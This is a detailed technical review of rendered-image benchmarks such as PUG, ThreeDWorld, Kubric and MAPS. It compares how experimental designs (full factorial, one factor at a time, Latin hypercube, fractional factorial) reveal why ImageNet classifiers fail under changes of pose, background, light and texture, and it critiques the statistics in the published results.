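The experiment most like those with PUG tested models that other researchers had trained to find the most prominent object in an image and outline it. The easy scenes showed a single ShapeNet object against a Polyhaven background, and the hard scenes added other objects around it. U²-Net, one of the best models, scored 0.825 on the easy scenes and 0.594 on the hard ones, out of a maximum of 1.

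Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since a single picture doesn't always show which of several objects is the target. The task was designed for several views of the same object, but the tested models could use only one. After further training on Kubric images, U²-Net scored 0.975 on the easy scenes and 0.909 on the hard ones. Much of the original error therefore came from unfamiliarity with these images or with the rule for choosing the target, and clutter made a much smaller difference after this training.

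None of these experiments tests which changes make an ImageNet classifier fail. Kubric could generate the images for such a test, but its developers built it for many vision tasks and offer little direct evidence on this question. Their closest experiment is a small pilot in which they trained a ResNet-50 to name ShapeNet objects on random backgrounds, then transferred it to standard benchmarks. The network closed about half of the gap between a weak baseline and a network trained on ImageNet. Like the similar ThreeDWorld experiment, this shows that a network can learn something about photographs from rendered images, but not how a network trained on photographs responds to a changed background or camera angle.

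### Comparing the three platforms

| | PUG | ThreeDWorld | Kubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Unreal Engine 5 | Unity, with V-Ray as an option | Blender's Cycles |
| Lighting | Set by each environment; seven light colours in PUG: ImageNet | One sun, panoramic skyboxes and indoor lamps | Lamps placed by the script, or panoramic photographs; light bounces between surfaces |
| Reported speed | About 1 second per image at 512 × 512 | 168 images per second at 256 × 256, high quality | Slower than rasterisation; one video dataset took about 3 CPU-years |
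| Openness | Images and Python code public; compiled scenes not listed on GitHub | Python code public; status of the simulator's source unconfirmed | Code, worker scripts and prepared assets public |
| Licence | CC BY-NC for the images, with a ban on training generative models | BSD 2-Clause for the Python package | Apache 2.0 for the code |

The speeds were measured on different hardware and different scenes, so the comparison is rough. Gan and colleagues measured theirs on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. At 168 images per second, rendering 1.3 million images would take a little over two hours, not counting the search for good positions. A PUG image has four times as many pixels, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

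The developers also disagree about ThreeDWorld's lighting. Greff and colleagues list it as lacking global illumination, the light that reaches a surface after bouncing off others. Schwartz and Alter said in the same year that it used "100% real-time global illumination". They may mean different things by the term, since a skybox can light an object from all sides without the software tracing any bounces. Ray tracing gives a white cup beside a red wall a red tinge, whereas light from a skybox alone would not. ThreeDWorld users can now also get such effects from V-Ray, a separate ray tracer listed among the help topics on *ThreeDWorld (TDW)*, the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

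An open licence for the software does not guarantee that others can use a dataset made with it. One of the 13 Kubric datasets, made to train a system that recognises body poses, uses commercial 3D models of people. The licences for those models forbid publishing the images, so other researchers would have to buy the same models and run the script themselves.

### Is ThreeDWorld closed source?

In 2023, *PUG* objected that ThreeDWorld's simulator is closed source, which limits what outsiders can contribute. The objection concerns the Unity program, which draws the scene and simulates the physics. The Python package, which mainly sends commands, is listed in Snyk's software package index (*tdw*) under a BSD 2-Clause licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

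Gan and colleagues did offer a download of ThreeDWorld's "full codebase", and its PyPI page lists a help topic called "C# source code". Unity programs are written in C#, so the developers may have made the simulator's code public or may share it on request. Whether the objection still holds is unconfirmed.

The closed code wouldn't matter for many controlled tests, because a researcher who wants to move a camera or change a material can use the existing commands. It becomes a problem when no command controls the factor of interest, or when a strange result might come from a rendering fault. The ThreeDWorld project is also unlikely to add many new features. Version 1.13.0.0 came out in May 2024 and was still current on PyPI in September 2026, and the project now promises only minor updates and bug fixes.

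## Should factors be varied one at a time or together?

A renderer can produce any combination of settings, so researchers must choose which ones to render. PUG: Animals contains every combination of its settings, PUG: ImageNet changes one setting at a time, and MAPS takes a scattered sample of combinations. This choice determines how much rendering is needed and which failures the images can reveal.

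### Every combination

A full factorial design contains every combination of the factor values, so its size is the product of the number of values for each factor. For PUG: Animals, this gives:

70 animals × 64 environments × 3 sizes × 4 textures × 4 camera angles = 215,040 images

Each animal has 3,072 images. The elephant appears on the road and in the museum in 48 matched pairs, and the same images can also be used to compare sizes or textures.

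Averages over a dataset that varies factors together need careful interpretation. Three of the four textures in PUG: Animals are sky, grass and asphalt, so three quarters of the images show an animal with an unnatural texture. A model's average accuracy in one environment, such as the museum, therefore mostly reflects its performance on these unnatural animals. A researcher interested in normal-looking animals can keep only the images with the default texture, which leaves 12 images per animal in each environment.

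### One change from a default scene

In a one-factor-at-a-time design, each image differs from a fixed default scene in a single factor. The numbers of values for each factor are added rather than multiplied, so each of the 724 assets in PUG: ImageNet needs only 122 images. The default environment is SaltFlats, which *PUG* describes as the most basic background, but the team rendered the light images in the Opera environment. A toaster under red light therefore differs from the default toaster in both light and background. To measure the effect of red light alone, a researcher should compare that image with the one under white light in the Opera.

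The lists of values also overlap. SaltFlats is one of the 64 environments, the default texture is one of the nine textures, and the yaw lists for the camera and the object both include zero. Going by these lists, four of the 122 images show the same default scene, so each asset has at most 119 different images.

The datasheet's description of PUG: ImageNet as a "random sample" of the possible combinations is misleading, because a random sample would consist almost entirely of images with several factors changed at once.

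A full factorial version would have been far too expensive. Changing one angle at a time takes 18 images each for the camera and the object, but combining the six values of yaw, pitch and roll gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 orientations for each. With 64 environments, 6 sizes, 9 textures and 7 lights as well, one asset would need:

64 × 216 × 216 × 6 × 9 × 7 = 1,128,701,952 images

At one second per image, the team's 64 GPUs would take about 204 days to render one toaster and about 400 years to render all 724 assets.

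Combining only two factors takes much less compute. Pairing every environment with every size gives 384 images per asset, or 278,016 in total, which the same GPUs could render in about 72 minutes.

### When two harmless changes cause a failure

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. In the invented example below, a classifier has to recognise umbrellas at two sizes and on two backgrounds.

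| | Plain background | Busy background |
|---|---|---|
| Normal size | 90% | 88% |
| Small | 87% | 40% |

A busy background alone lowers accuracy on umbrellas from 90% to 88%, and a small size alone lowers it to 87%. If the two effects added up, accuracy on small umbrellas against busy backgrounds would be 85%. It is 40%, so the interaction is −45 points. In general, the interaction is the accuracy with both changes, minus the accuracy with each change alone, plus the accuracy with neither, which here is 40 − 88 − 87 + 90 = −45.

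A researcher who varied one factor at a time would get the 90%, 88% and 87% but never render the fourth case, and would naturally conclude that size and background hardly matter. Adding more umbrellas wouldn't help, because none of them would be both small and on a busy background.

A full factorial design includes the fourth case, but a researcher can still misread the results by averaging over one factor at a time. Average accuracy is 89% at normal size and 63.5% at small size, so shrinking the object seems to lower accuracy by 25.5 points. Changing the background seems to lower it by 24.5 points. These averages are correct, but they suggest two separate weaknesses when the model does badly only on one combination of size and background.

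Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, found a similar case in a real classifier. The 3DB software renders combinations of 3D objects, environments and changes chosen by a researcher, and records the model's answers. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using 3D models from 16 classes. The network usually recognised an orange enlarged to twice its size, but failed to do so in one brightly lit mountain scene.

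This result comes from only one orange and one fairly old network. The panoramic photograph behind the orange also lit it, so the lighting, rather than the scenery, could be the cause. Still, a researcher who varied the zoom against one background, then varied the background at one zoom, could easily have missed the failure.

Leclerc and colleagues also found that some effects depended on the object. Changing the background affected accuracy on the orange and lemon much more than on the tennis ball, and rotation mattered more for uneven objects such as the drill. PUG: ImageNet can reveal interactions of this kind because every asset goes through the same list of changes, but it can't show whether two changes to the same object make each other's effects worse.

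### A scattered sample

Latin hypercube sampling is a way to vary many factors together without rendering every combination. The researcher decides how many images to make, divides each factor's range into that many equal slices, and uses each slice in exactly one image.

Suppose a researcher can afford four images and wants to vary the camera's distance from 1 to 5 metres and the background's colour saturation from 0 to 1. The distance slices are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 metres, and the saturation slices are 0–0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–0.75 and 0.75–1. The researcher shuffles the distance slices, pairs them with the saturation slices, and picks a random value within each slice. One possible result is:

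| Image | Distance | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 m | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4.7 m | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.9 m | 0.83 |

These four images have four different distances and four different saturations, whereas a full factorial design with four images would have only two of each.

The shuffle can still leave the distance slices in order by chance. The most distant object would then also have the most saturated background, and the two effects would be impossible to separate. This is a serious risk with four images but a small one with thousands. With 5,000, the accidental correlation between two factors is typically around 0.01.

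Galella and colleagues varied nine factors across 5,000 images per mesh: the background's hue and saturation; the camera's distance, roll and two viewing angles; and the light's power and two angles. A full factorial design with three values per factor would need 19,683 images, and ten values per factor would need a billion. To check whether 5,000 images were enough, they repeated their analysis with smaller samples and looked at how much the estimates changed.

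A sample like this can reveal interactions if the analysis tests for them. In the umbrella example, if size and busyness varied continuously, about a quarter of the images would have both a small umbrella and a busy background. Galella and colleagues fitted one equation with a separate term for each factor and another that also had terms for pairs of factors, which are needed to show that two factors make each other's effects worse.

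Rare failures are harder to find. If a model fails only when two factors are both in a particular tenth of their ranges, about 50 of the 5,000 images will show it. If the failure requires three factors to be in such ranges, only about five will. An equation that describes broad trends may miss both kinds of failure.

The sample also has no matched pairs, since any two images normally differ in all nine factors. If a classifier recognises one strawberry image and misses another, the researcher can't tell from those two images which change mattered and has to use the fitted equation instead. To examine two factors more closely, Galella and colleagues rendered a strawberry at every combination of 100 background hues and 100 horizontal camera angles, with everything else fixed. This full factorial design took 10,000 images, twice as many as their sample of all nine factors for a mesh.

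### Using only a fraction of the combinations

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes borrowing the fractional factorial design from industrial and agricultural statistics. This design tests only a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations of factor values. Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations, of which Sarkar's version uses eight. The researcher then measures which factors affect the model's errors and makes new training images to correct the weaknesses.

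The design needs only eight combinations because the first three factors determine the other two. If "low" counts as −1 and "high" as +1, the fourth factor's value is the product of the first and second, and the fifth's is the product of the first and third. This requires fewer images, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

In the umbrella example, let size be the first factor, background the second and light the fourth. Small, busy and coloured count as "high". If light has no effect at all, the results are:

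| Size | Background | Light, set by the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Plain | Coloured | 90% |
| Normal | Busy | White | 88% |
| Small | Plain | White | 87% |
| Small | Busy | Coloured | 40% |

Average accuracy is 65% under coloured light and 87.5% under white light. The researcher would conclude that coloured light lowers accuracy by 22.5 percentage points, although the whole difference comes from the interaction between size and background. The third and fifth factors wouldn't help, because each of these four rows would appear twice.

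Sarkar labels this design "Resolution IV", a statistical term for designs in which no single factor's effect is mixed with an interaction between two others. That label is wrong for these rules. With 16 combinations, a researcher could separate the effects of all five factors and all ten two-factor interactions, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

Sarkar used 5,000 balanced images in the first experiment and 400 in the second. This gives more reliable results than the eight-image version would, but it doesn't show that eight would have been enough.

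### What Sarkar's experiments found

The analysis groups the images by the value of one factor and compares how much the model's average error varies between groups with how much the error varies within each group. The ratio, called F, is around 1 if the factor has no effect. Sarkar calculates it separately for each factor, a method known as one-way analysis of variance, and adjusts for the number of tests.

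The first experiment used dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes. Sarkar trained a small network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, using 30,000 images with two deliberate flaws. Squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes had only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The network scored 100% on these images but 49.9% on a balanced test set, where guessing would give about 33%.

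Orientation had an F of 45.9, so that flaw was easy to see. Horizontal position had an F of only 2.1. This was statistically significant, but lower than the 5.8 for scale, which Sarkar hadn't tampered with. By Sarkar's own rules, scale should also have counted as a weakness, because it was significant and has nothing to do with the correct answer, but the results table doesn't classify it as one.

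The low figure for position probably comes from an interaction between shape and position. A network that relies on position will label a square correctly on the left and wrongly on the right, but do the opposite with a heart. Averaged over all shapes, its error is about the same everywhere, so it could depend entirely on position and still have an F near 1. Testing shape and position together would expose this dependence much more clearly. Sarkar acknowledges that the method measures only the separate effects of factors and that interactions may need a larger design and a different analysis.

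Sarkar then trained the network further on new images aimed at the two flaws, and accuracy rose to 79.0%. The same number of images drawn at random from the balanced dataset raised it to 82.4%, and another form of broad random sampling raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats these two results as an ideal reference because they require balanced data. But anyone with a controllable renderer can generate balanced data, so the method's advantage is in finding the flaws, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the targeted images for training.

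In the second experiment, a network had to mark the objects in simple computer-generated scenes. Its training scenes varied only the objects' material, while the light's direction and brightness, the background, the camera angle and the amount of overlap stayed fixed. Background complexity had by far the highest F, at 89.8. On a score where 1 means the marked regions match perfectly, further training raised the network from 0.948 to 0.9995 with targeted scenes and to 1.000 with random scenes, so the task was too easy to separate the methods.

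Sarkar also added a penalty during training to make the network ignore the background and the light's direction. The F values for both factors fell, but the F value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network shifted its dependence from one factor to another. The rise might also have occurred because F is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. The network's score was 0.998 by then, and when errors are nearly constant within each group, even a tiny difference between groups gives a large F.

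The third experiment used a faulty image generator in which changing an object's style also changed its size. The F value for style rose from 2.4 with a correct generator to 7.1 with the faulty one, while the F value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. This kind of check could help with photorealistic datasets, where changing the environment may also change the light. However, Sarkar could compare the results with those from a correct generator, which a researcher usually won't have.

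All three experiments used simple graphics and small networks, and Sarkar planted the flaws in advance. The method has not been tested on photorealistic images or large pretrained models. The general approach is also less new to vision than Sarkar suggests, since PUG: Animals already had a full factorial design in 2023.

### Combining the designs

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) varies factors both one at a time and together. It tests what information about viewing direction can be read from vision models without training them further. The basic scenes contain a red and a blue sphere. Separate versions each change only one factor, which is the shapes, the light's position, the objects' colours or the floor, and another randomises all four. The last version replaces the spheres with scanned household objects in realistic surroundings.

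The cameras and the centres of the objects stay in the same places throughout, so the correct answers don't change. If a model performs well under each single change but fails when all the factors vary together, an interaction is a likely cause, though the researcher would still have to test smaller combinations to identify the factors responsible. Testing each change alone and then all of them together takes far fewer images than a full factorial design, and it avoids the mistake of assuming that individually harmless changes must be harmless together.

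### What each design lets a researcher conclude

With PUG: Animals, a researcher can measure how much changing the environment affects a model on average, and whether the effect is larger for small animals than for large ones. The results apply only to the values in the dataset. For example, the camera angles are 0, 45, 225 and 315 degrees, so the dataset can't be used to test how a model performs at 135 degrees.

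Failures on PUG: ImageNet are more informative than successes. If a classifier recognises a toaster in the default scene but misses it after a single change, that change caused the failure for that toaster in that scene. If it still recognises the toaster, the same change may cause a failure on another background or from another angle. A claim such as "this model is robust to size" would therefore have to be limited to objects on the salt flats.

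The MAPS sample supports claims about which factors and pairs of factors matter most across the whole range of scenes, but those claims depend on the range chosen for each factor. Camera roll covers the full circle, so half of the images are tilted more than 90 degrees from upright, and the estimated effect of lighting is partly its effect on upside-down objects. A narrower range of roll could change the ranking of factors.

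An eight-image fractional design is suitable only for a first search. If the results suggest that coloured light is harmful, the researcher should vary the light while holding size and background fixed before concluding that the light is the cause.

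## Which changes make ImageNet classifiers fail on PUG: ImageNet?

In 2023, Bordes and colleagues tested thirteen pretrained models on PUG: ImageNet, and all of them did badly whichever factor changed. ResNet-50 labels 81.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, but its best score on the rendered images was 38.1%. The models failed more often on objects lying on their side or upside down than on objects facing another way. Scores were lowest under coloured light, but the team rendered those images in a different environment from most of the others, so the light may not be the main cause.

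### The 2023 scores

The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in percent, of five of the models, averaged over all 724 assets and all values of each factor. ViT-Large and Swin are transformers. The CLIP model is the version of ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million captioned images.

| Factor changed | ResNet-50 | ViT-Large | Swin | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet photographs) | 81.5 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 72.8 |
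| Camera yaw | 38.1 | 52.2 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| Camera pitch | 33.1 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Camera roll | 26.9 | 37.1 | 41.8 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Object yaw | 38.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| Object pitch | 23.6 | 30.4 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Object roll | 22.9 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| Size | 35.7 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 35.0 | 41.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 30.9 | 33.0 |
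| Light | 13.6 | 8.9 | 19.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Each score for size or for one kind of rotation comes from 4,344 images, six per asset. The margin of error is a few points at most, so chance could explain a one-point difference between two models but not a ten-point difference.

Swin had the highest score of all thirteen models on every factor except texture, where ViT-Large and CLIP did slightly better. ViT-Base, a smaller relative of ViT-Large, scores slightly higher than Swin on ImageNet (84.3% versus 83.6%), but Swin beat it on every factor in PUG: ImageNet, by margins ranging from 10.1 points for camera roll to 19.9 for size.

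*PUG* is not quite clear about which ViT-Base this was. The main text calls it a ViT-B32, which cuts each image into patches 32 pixels wide, but the appendix gives a patch size of 16. Anyone repeating the comparison should try both.

BLIP, a vision-language model, scored between 0.4% and 0.9% on every factor. Random guessing among the dataset's 151 classes would give about 0.7%, so something probably went wrong in the test.

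Guessing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels would give only 0.1% accuracy, so BLIP's scores suggest that it chose from captions for just the 151 classes. If CLIP also chose from 151 classes while ResNet-50 chose from all 1,000, CLIP had an easier task. The paper gives the wording of the captions but not the number of classes they covered.

### Turning and tilting

Turning the camera around an object had almost the same effect as turning the object itself. The two yaw scores differ by less than two points for every model. A small difference is expected on the salt flats, where the background changes little as the camera circles the object, and it suggests that the renderer applied the rotations correctly.

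Tilting objects lowered accuracy more than turning them. ResNet-50 recognised 38.0% of objects when they were turned left or right, 23.6% when they were tipped forwards or backwards (pitch), and 22.9% when they were tilted sideways (roll). Every other model except BLIP also did worse on tilted objects than on turned ones. This is probably because people photograph cars and toasters from many sides but rarely upside down.

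The choice of angles exaggerates the gap but can't explain all of it. The yaw values include zero, so a sixth of the yaw images show the object in its default position, while the pitch and roll values don't include zero. But even if ResNet-50 had recognised every object in the default position, it would have averaged 25.6% over the other five object yaw angles, which is above its scores for pitch and roll.

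The evidence is slightly weaker for the camera. Under the same extreme assumption, ResNet-50's average accuracy over the other five camera yaw angles would be 25.7%, just below its 26.9% for camera roll. If its accuracy in the default position were a more believable 60%, the average would be 33.7%, and yaw would again reduce accuracy less than roll.

These results cover only large tilts. The roll values are 45, 90, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees, so five of the six leave the object at least 90 degrees from upright. A model that fails at these angles may still classify a slightly tilted photo correctly.

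Rolling the object also lowered accuracy more than rolling the camera did, for every model except BLIP. ViT-Base scored 31.7% with a rolled camera and 20.5% with a rolled object. Rolling the camera rotates the whole picture, so the object still stands on the ground. A rolled object no longer matches its surroundings, and the camera may also see its underside, depending on which way the object faces. Either could explain the lower accuracy, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

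### The missing score for the default scene

ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on photographs and 22.9% on rolled objects, but rolling may not account for all of the 58.6-point difference. The images of rolled objects are also rendered, cover 151 classes, and are set on a salt flat. Measuring the effect of rolling would require a score for the same objects upright in the same place, which *PUG* does not report separately.

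How much rolling and turning the objects hurt ResNet-50 depends on its accuracy in the default scene, which is missing. If it recognised 70% of the objects there, rolling them lowered accuracy by 47 points and turning them lowered it by 32. If it recognised only 45%, the drops were 22 and 7 points. In the second case, the model would be fairly robust to turning, and most of its errors would have some other cause, such as the rendering.

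The differences between factors are more reliable, because all the factors except light start from the same default scene. Whatever the missing score is, rolling an object lowered ResNet-50's score by about 15 points more than turning it did. Moving a normal-sized object from the salt flats to the other environments lowered the score by about 6 points more, on average, than resizing it on the salt flats.

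The average for texture slightly understates the effect of changing it, because one of the nine textures is the default. If ResNet-50 recognised 60% of the objects in the default scene, it averaged 22.9% on the eight altered textures, which would make changing the texture as harmful as rolling the object.

Anyone with the dataset could calculate the missing score by running a model on its images of the default scene, one for each asset.

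### Coloured lamps in the opera house

Every model except BLIP had its lowest score on the images that vary the colour of the light, from 3.3% for one of the CLIP models to 19.1% for Swin. The low scores could come from the coloured lamps, the Opera environment in which the team rendered these images, or both. Separate scores for the white-lamp images would show how hard the Opera environment is without coloured light, but the published score averages over all seven colours.

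CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 4.3% accuracy over the seven lamp colours in the Opera. It can have scored at most about 30% under the white lamp (7 × 4.3%), and only if it failed on every image under the other six. Its average over all 64 environments was 33.0%. The Opera with a white lamp must therefore have been harder for this model than the average environment, and probably much harder, since the model is unlikely to have failed on every coloured image.

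The same calculation for ResNet-50 allows any accuracy up to 95% under the white lamp, so we can't conclude anything about that model from it. We can reasonably say that the models did very badly on coloured light in the Opera, but not that they are more sensitive to light than to any other factor.

### Does ImageNet accuracy predict robustness?

Bordes and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on each factor. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The results ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll, and eight of the ten were positive. None was statistically significant, which *PUG* presents as confirmation that no significant relationship exists.

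That wording is correct, but the result doesn't show that ImageNet accuracy and robustness are unrelated, because the test included too few models to detect anything but a very strong relationship. A correlation of 0.61 has the reported p-value of 0.08 only if it comes from about nine models, and with nine models a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlation for background was 0.43, but with only nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.85, so the data are about as consistent with a strong relationship as with none.

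*PUG* gives ImageNet scores for twelve models, not nine. At least five of the ten reported correlations can be reproduced by leaving out DINOv2, Flava (another vision-language model) and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion captioned images. The team doesn't explain why these three are missing. With all twelve models, the correlation for camera roll is about 0.60 and its p-value falls to about 0.04. This doesn't establish a relationship either, because one p-value below 0.05 in ten tests could easily occur by chance.

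A bigger problem is that the calculation mixes CLIP models with models trained on ImageNet's labels. The CLIP models score lower on ImageNet because they didn't train on those labels, yet they do well on many of the rendered images. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 8.7 points lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but higher on every factor except light. Combining the two kinds of model can hide a relationship that exists within each kind.

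For camera yaw, the reported correlation between performance on ImageNet and on PUG: ImageNet is 0.12, but it is about 0.52 among the seven models that don't use captions and about 0.92 among the four CLIP models. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the correlations suggest that, within one family, models that are better on ImageNet also tend to be better on PUG: ImageNet. The comparison between Swin and ViT-Base supports the more modest claim that a small advantage on ImageNet doesn't guarantee better results when the scene changes.

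### A bachelor's thesis with a baseline

*Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (Gutbier, 2025) reports a similar test and includes a score close to the one that PUG lacks. It is a bachelor's thesis from the University of Bamberg, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it covers only seven classes, but it gives enough detail for readers to check many of its conclusions.

Gutbier wrote the plug-in because Meta's published Python code for PUG was incomplete and no longer worked, and the part that runs inside Unreal Engine wasn't available. The new plug-in runs entirely within Unreal Engine 5. It takes about 0.06 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, so the whole dataset would take about an hour and a half.

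The dataset is a full factorial design:

8 environments × 7 classes × 4 meshes × 6 materials × 4 light colours × 8 camera positions × 2 fog settings = 86,016 images

The classes are dial phone, desk, cup, banana, hammer, umbrella and chest. Gutbier used only free assets, and good ones were scarce. He dropped oranges because people couldn't recognise them once the material or light changed.

Gutbier tested eight models on all the images, then looked separately at the 224 images with a front view, the original material, white light and no fog. Only the object and background vary in these images, so they are close to a default scene. The table below compares four of the models, using the ImageNet scores Gutbier quotes.

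| Model | ImageNet | Near-default scenes | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 36.6% | 13.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8% | 56.7% | 23.5% |
| Swin-B | 83.6% | 57.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | about 85% | 63.4% | 25.5% |

Gutbier concludes that the severe drop on the full dataset must come from the added changes and not from poor 3D models, because every classifier did much better on the near-default scenes. But the added changes explain only part of the drop. ResNet-50 lost 44 points between ImageNet and the near-default scenes, and a further 24 points once the material, light or viewpoint was changed. For Swin-B, the two losses were about equal.

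The first loss could have several causes, including the rendering, the backgrounds and the choice of classes. ImageNet has separate labels for "cup" and "coffee mug", for example, so a sensible answer may count as wrong. Whatever the cause, ResNet-50's result shows that comparing scores on rendered images directly with ImageNet accuracy can be misleading.

The near-default scores are also less precise than they seem, because the 32 images in each class show only four objects, each against eight backgrounds. One badly made umbrella could change the score for umbrellas by 25 points. Gutbier argues that 32 images per class is similar to the 50 in ImageNet's validation set, but those 50 photographs usually all show different objects.

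### Which factors mattered in the thesis

Gutbier breaks down the results by factor mainly for ConvNeXt-Large, a modern convolutional network and the best of the eight models. It scored 70.5% on the near-default scenes and 37.5% overall. Each score below averages over all combinations of the other factors.

| Factor | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Front, 61% | Right side, 27% | 34 points |
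| Material | Original, 49% | Checkerboard, 25% | 24 points |
| Background | Sahara desert, 42% | Slate quarry, 32% | 10 points |
| Light colour | White, 40% | Blue, 35% | 5 points |
| Fog | With fog, 40% | Without fog, 36% | 4 points |

The thesis's result for camera position seems to contradict PUG, where turning was one of the mildest changes. Moving the camera from the front to the side lowered accuracy by more than half. Accuracy was much higher from the back, at 54%, than from the side.

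The two studies used different angles, which may explain the disagreement. PUG's yaw values are 0, 45, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees. If the objects face the camera at 0 degrees, only one of these is a full side view, and the average could hide a serious weakness at that angle. The objects matter too, since turning a ball doesn't change how it looks but turning an umbrella or a hammer may. PUG's average over 724 assets is the better guide to objects in general, but the thesis shows that a single yaw score can hide large differences between angles.

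Light colour had a small effect in Gutbier's thesis. Swin-B, a version of the model that did best on PUG: ImageNet, scored 30% under red light and 29% under white. In PUG, Swin averaged 19.1% over the seven lamp colours in the Opera, compared with 42.0% over the different backgrounds. The thesis results make it more likely that the Opera, rather than the lamp colours, caused much of that drop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of Gutbier's environments are outdoors, where daylight can weaken the effect of a coloured lamp.

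The scores for the different materials don't fully support Gutbier's view that they are evidence of texture bias, the tendency of a model to recognise objects by their surface pattern more than by their shape. Painting the objects plain white, which removes their texture, lowered accuracy by 11 points. The checkerboard also removes the texture, but it lowered accuracy by 24 points, so more than half of its effect must come from something else. The squares add strong edges, which could make the object's shape harder to detect.

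*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the idea of texture bias more directly, using photographs. In one test, the researchers used a filter to smooth away fine texture while keeping the edges. In another, they cut the photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys much of the shape. Average relative accuracy, presumably the share of normal accuracy that remained, was 0.62 after smoothing and 0.24 after shuffling. In 88% of ImageNet's classes, losing local shape reduced accuracy more than losing texture. A low score on an object with an unfamiliar texture can therefore result from a misleading pattern, and doesn't show that the model wasn't using shape.

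The fog result was unexpected. Gutbier suggests that fog hides a cluttered background and makes the object in front stand out. ConvNeXt-Large did best in two deserts and worst in the quarry and a city square, which fits this idea. However, the fog looked much thicker in some environments than in others, and in some images it almost hid the object as well. Gutbier says the explanation needs further testing.

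Leaving out BLIP, only 9 of the 120 scores that Bordes and colleagues published for PUG: ImageNet are above 50%. Gutbier's thesis could therefore mislead readers with its claim that similar models typically stay above 50% on this dataset.

### Results for newer models

A brief search found no published PUG: ImageNet scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, though larger collections of benchmark results may contain some. The most recent scores that are easy to find are from 2023, which is too old to show how accurate current models are under these changes.

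Researchers have continued to use the PUG images and the general method. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) uses PUG's animal images to test models on combinations they haven't seen before, such as a penguin in a desert. Leinberger (2026), a master's thesis from the same Bamberg department as Gutbier's, is closer to PUG: ImageNet. It studies foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 with two new image sets made in Unreal Engine 5 from ShapeNet objects matched to ImageNet's classes.

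## Do convolutional networks and transformers fail on different changes?

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A standard transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any two of them, however far apart.

These designs might lead to different weaknesses. If a post hides the middle of a bicycle, for example, a transformer may have an advantage because it can relate the front wheel directly to the back one. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) looked for such differences in ThreeDWorld scenes, and Galella and colleagues compared 20 models with MAPS. In both studies, the two families struggled with mostly the same changes, mainly small objects and views from unusual heights. The differences between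 them were smaller. Modern convolutional networks usually did better on unusual views, and transformers did slightly better on partly hidden objects.

### The objects and scenes in MAPS

Galella and colleagues found the 2,618 meshes in MAPS by searching Sketchfab for every ImageNet class. They kept only photorealistic ones, with at most eight candidates per class, and left out AI-generated models and any whose artist had opted out of AI use. Every mesh has a licence that allows commercial use, unlike the images in PUG. The team promised to release the meshes and code when the paper is published.

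The dataset covers more than 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles but only about 13% of its mammals, mainly because it includes just 5 of the 118 dog breeds.

The team centred each mesh and scaled it so that its farthest point lies 0.5 units from the centre. A lighthouse and a thimble therefore have the same reach. The nine factors have these ranges:

| Part of the scene | Factor | Range |
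|---|---|---|
| Background | Hue | Full colour circle |
| Background | Saturation | 0 to 1 |
| Camera | Azimuth (angle around the object) | Full circle |
| Camera | Elevation | 180 degrees |
| Camera | Distance | 1 to 8 units |
| Camera | Roll | Full circle |
| Light | Azimuth | Full circle |
| Light | Elevation | 180 degrees |
| Light | Power | 0.1 to 1 |

To compare models, the team sorted the 560 classes into 20 groups by meaning and took five classes from each group. The five mammal classes, for example, are a hyena, a polar bear and three breeds of dog. The paper is inconsistent about whether the analysis used every mesh in these classes or only 100 meshes.

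Fifteen of the models are convolutional networks, from AlexNet to three sizes of the modern ConvNeXt. The other five are transformers (two sizes of ViT and three of Swin). All 20 learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in training images can't explain differences between them.

### Reading a coefficient

For each image, Galella and colleagues calculated the decision margin:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

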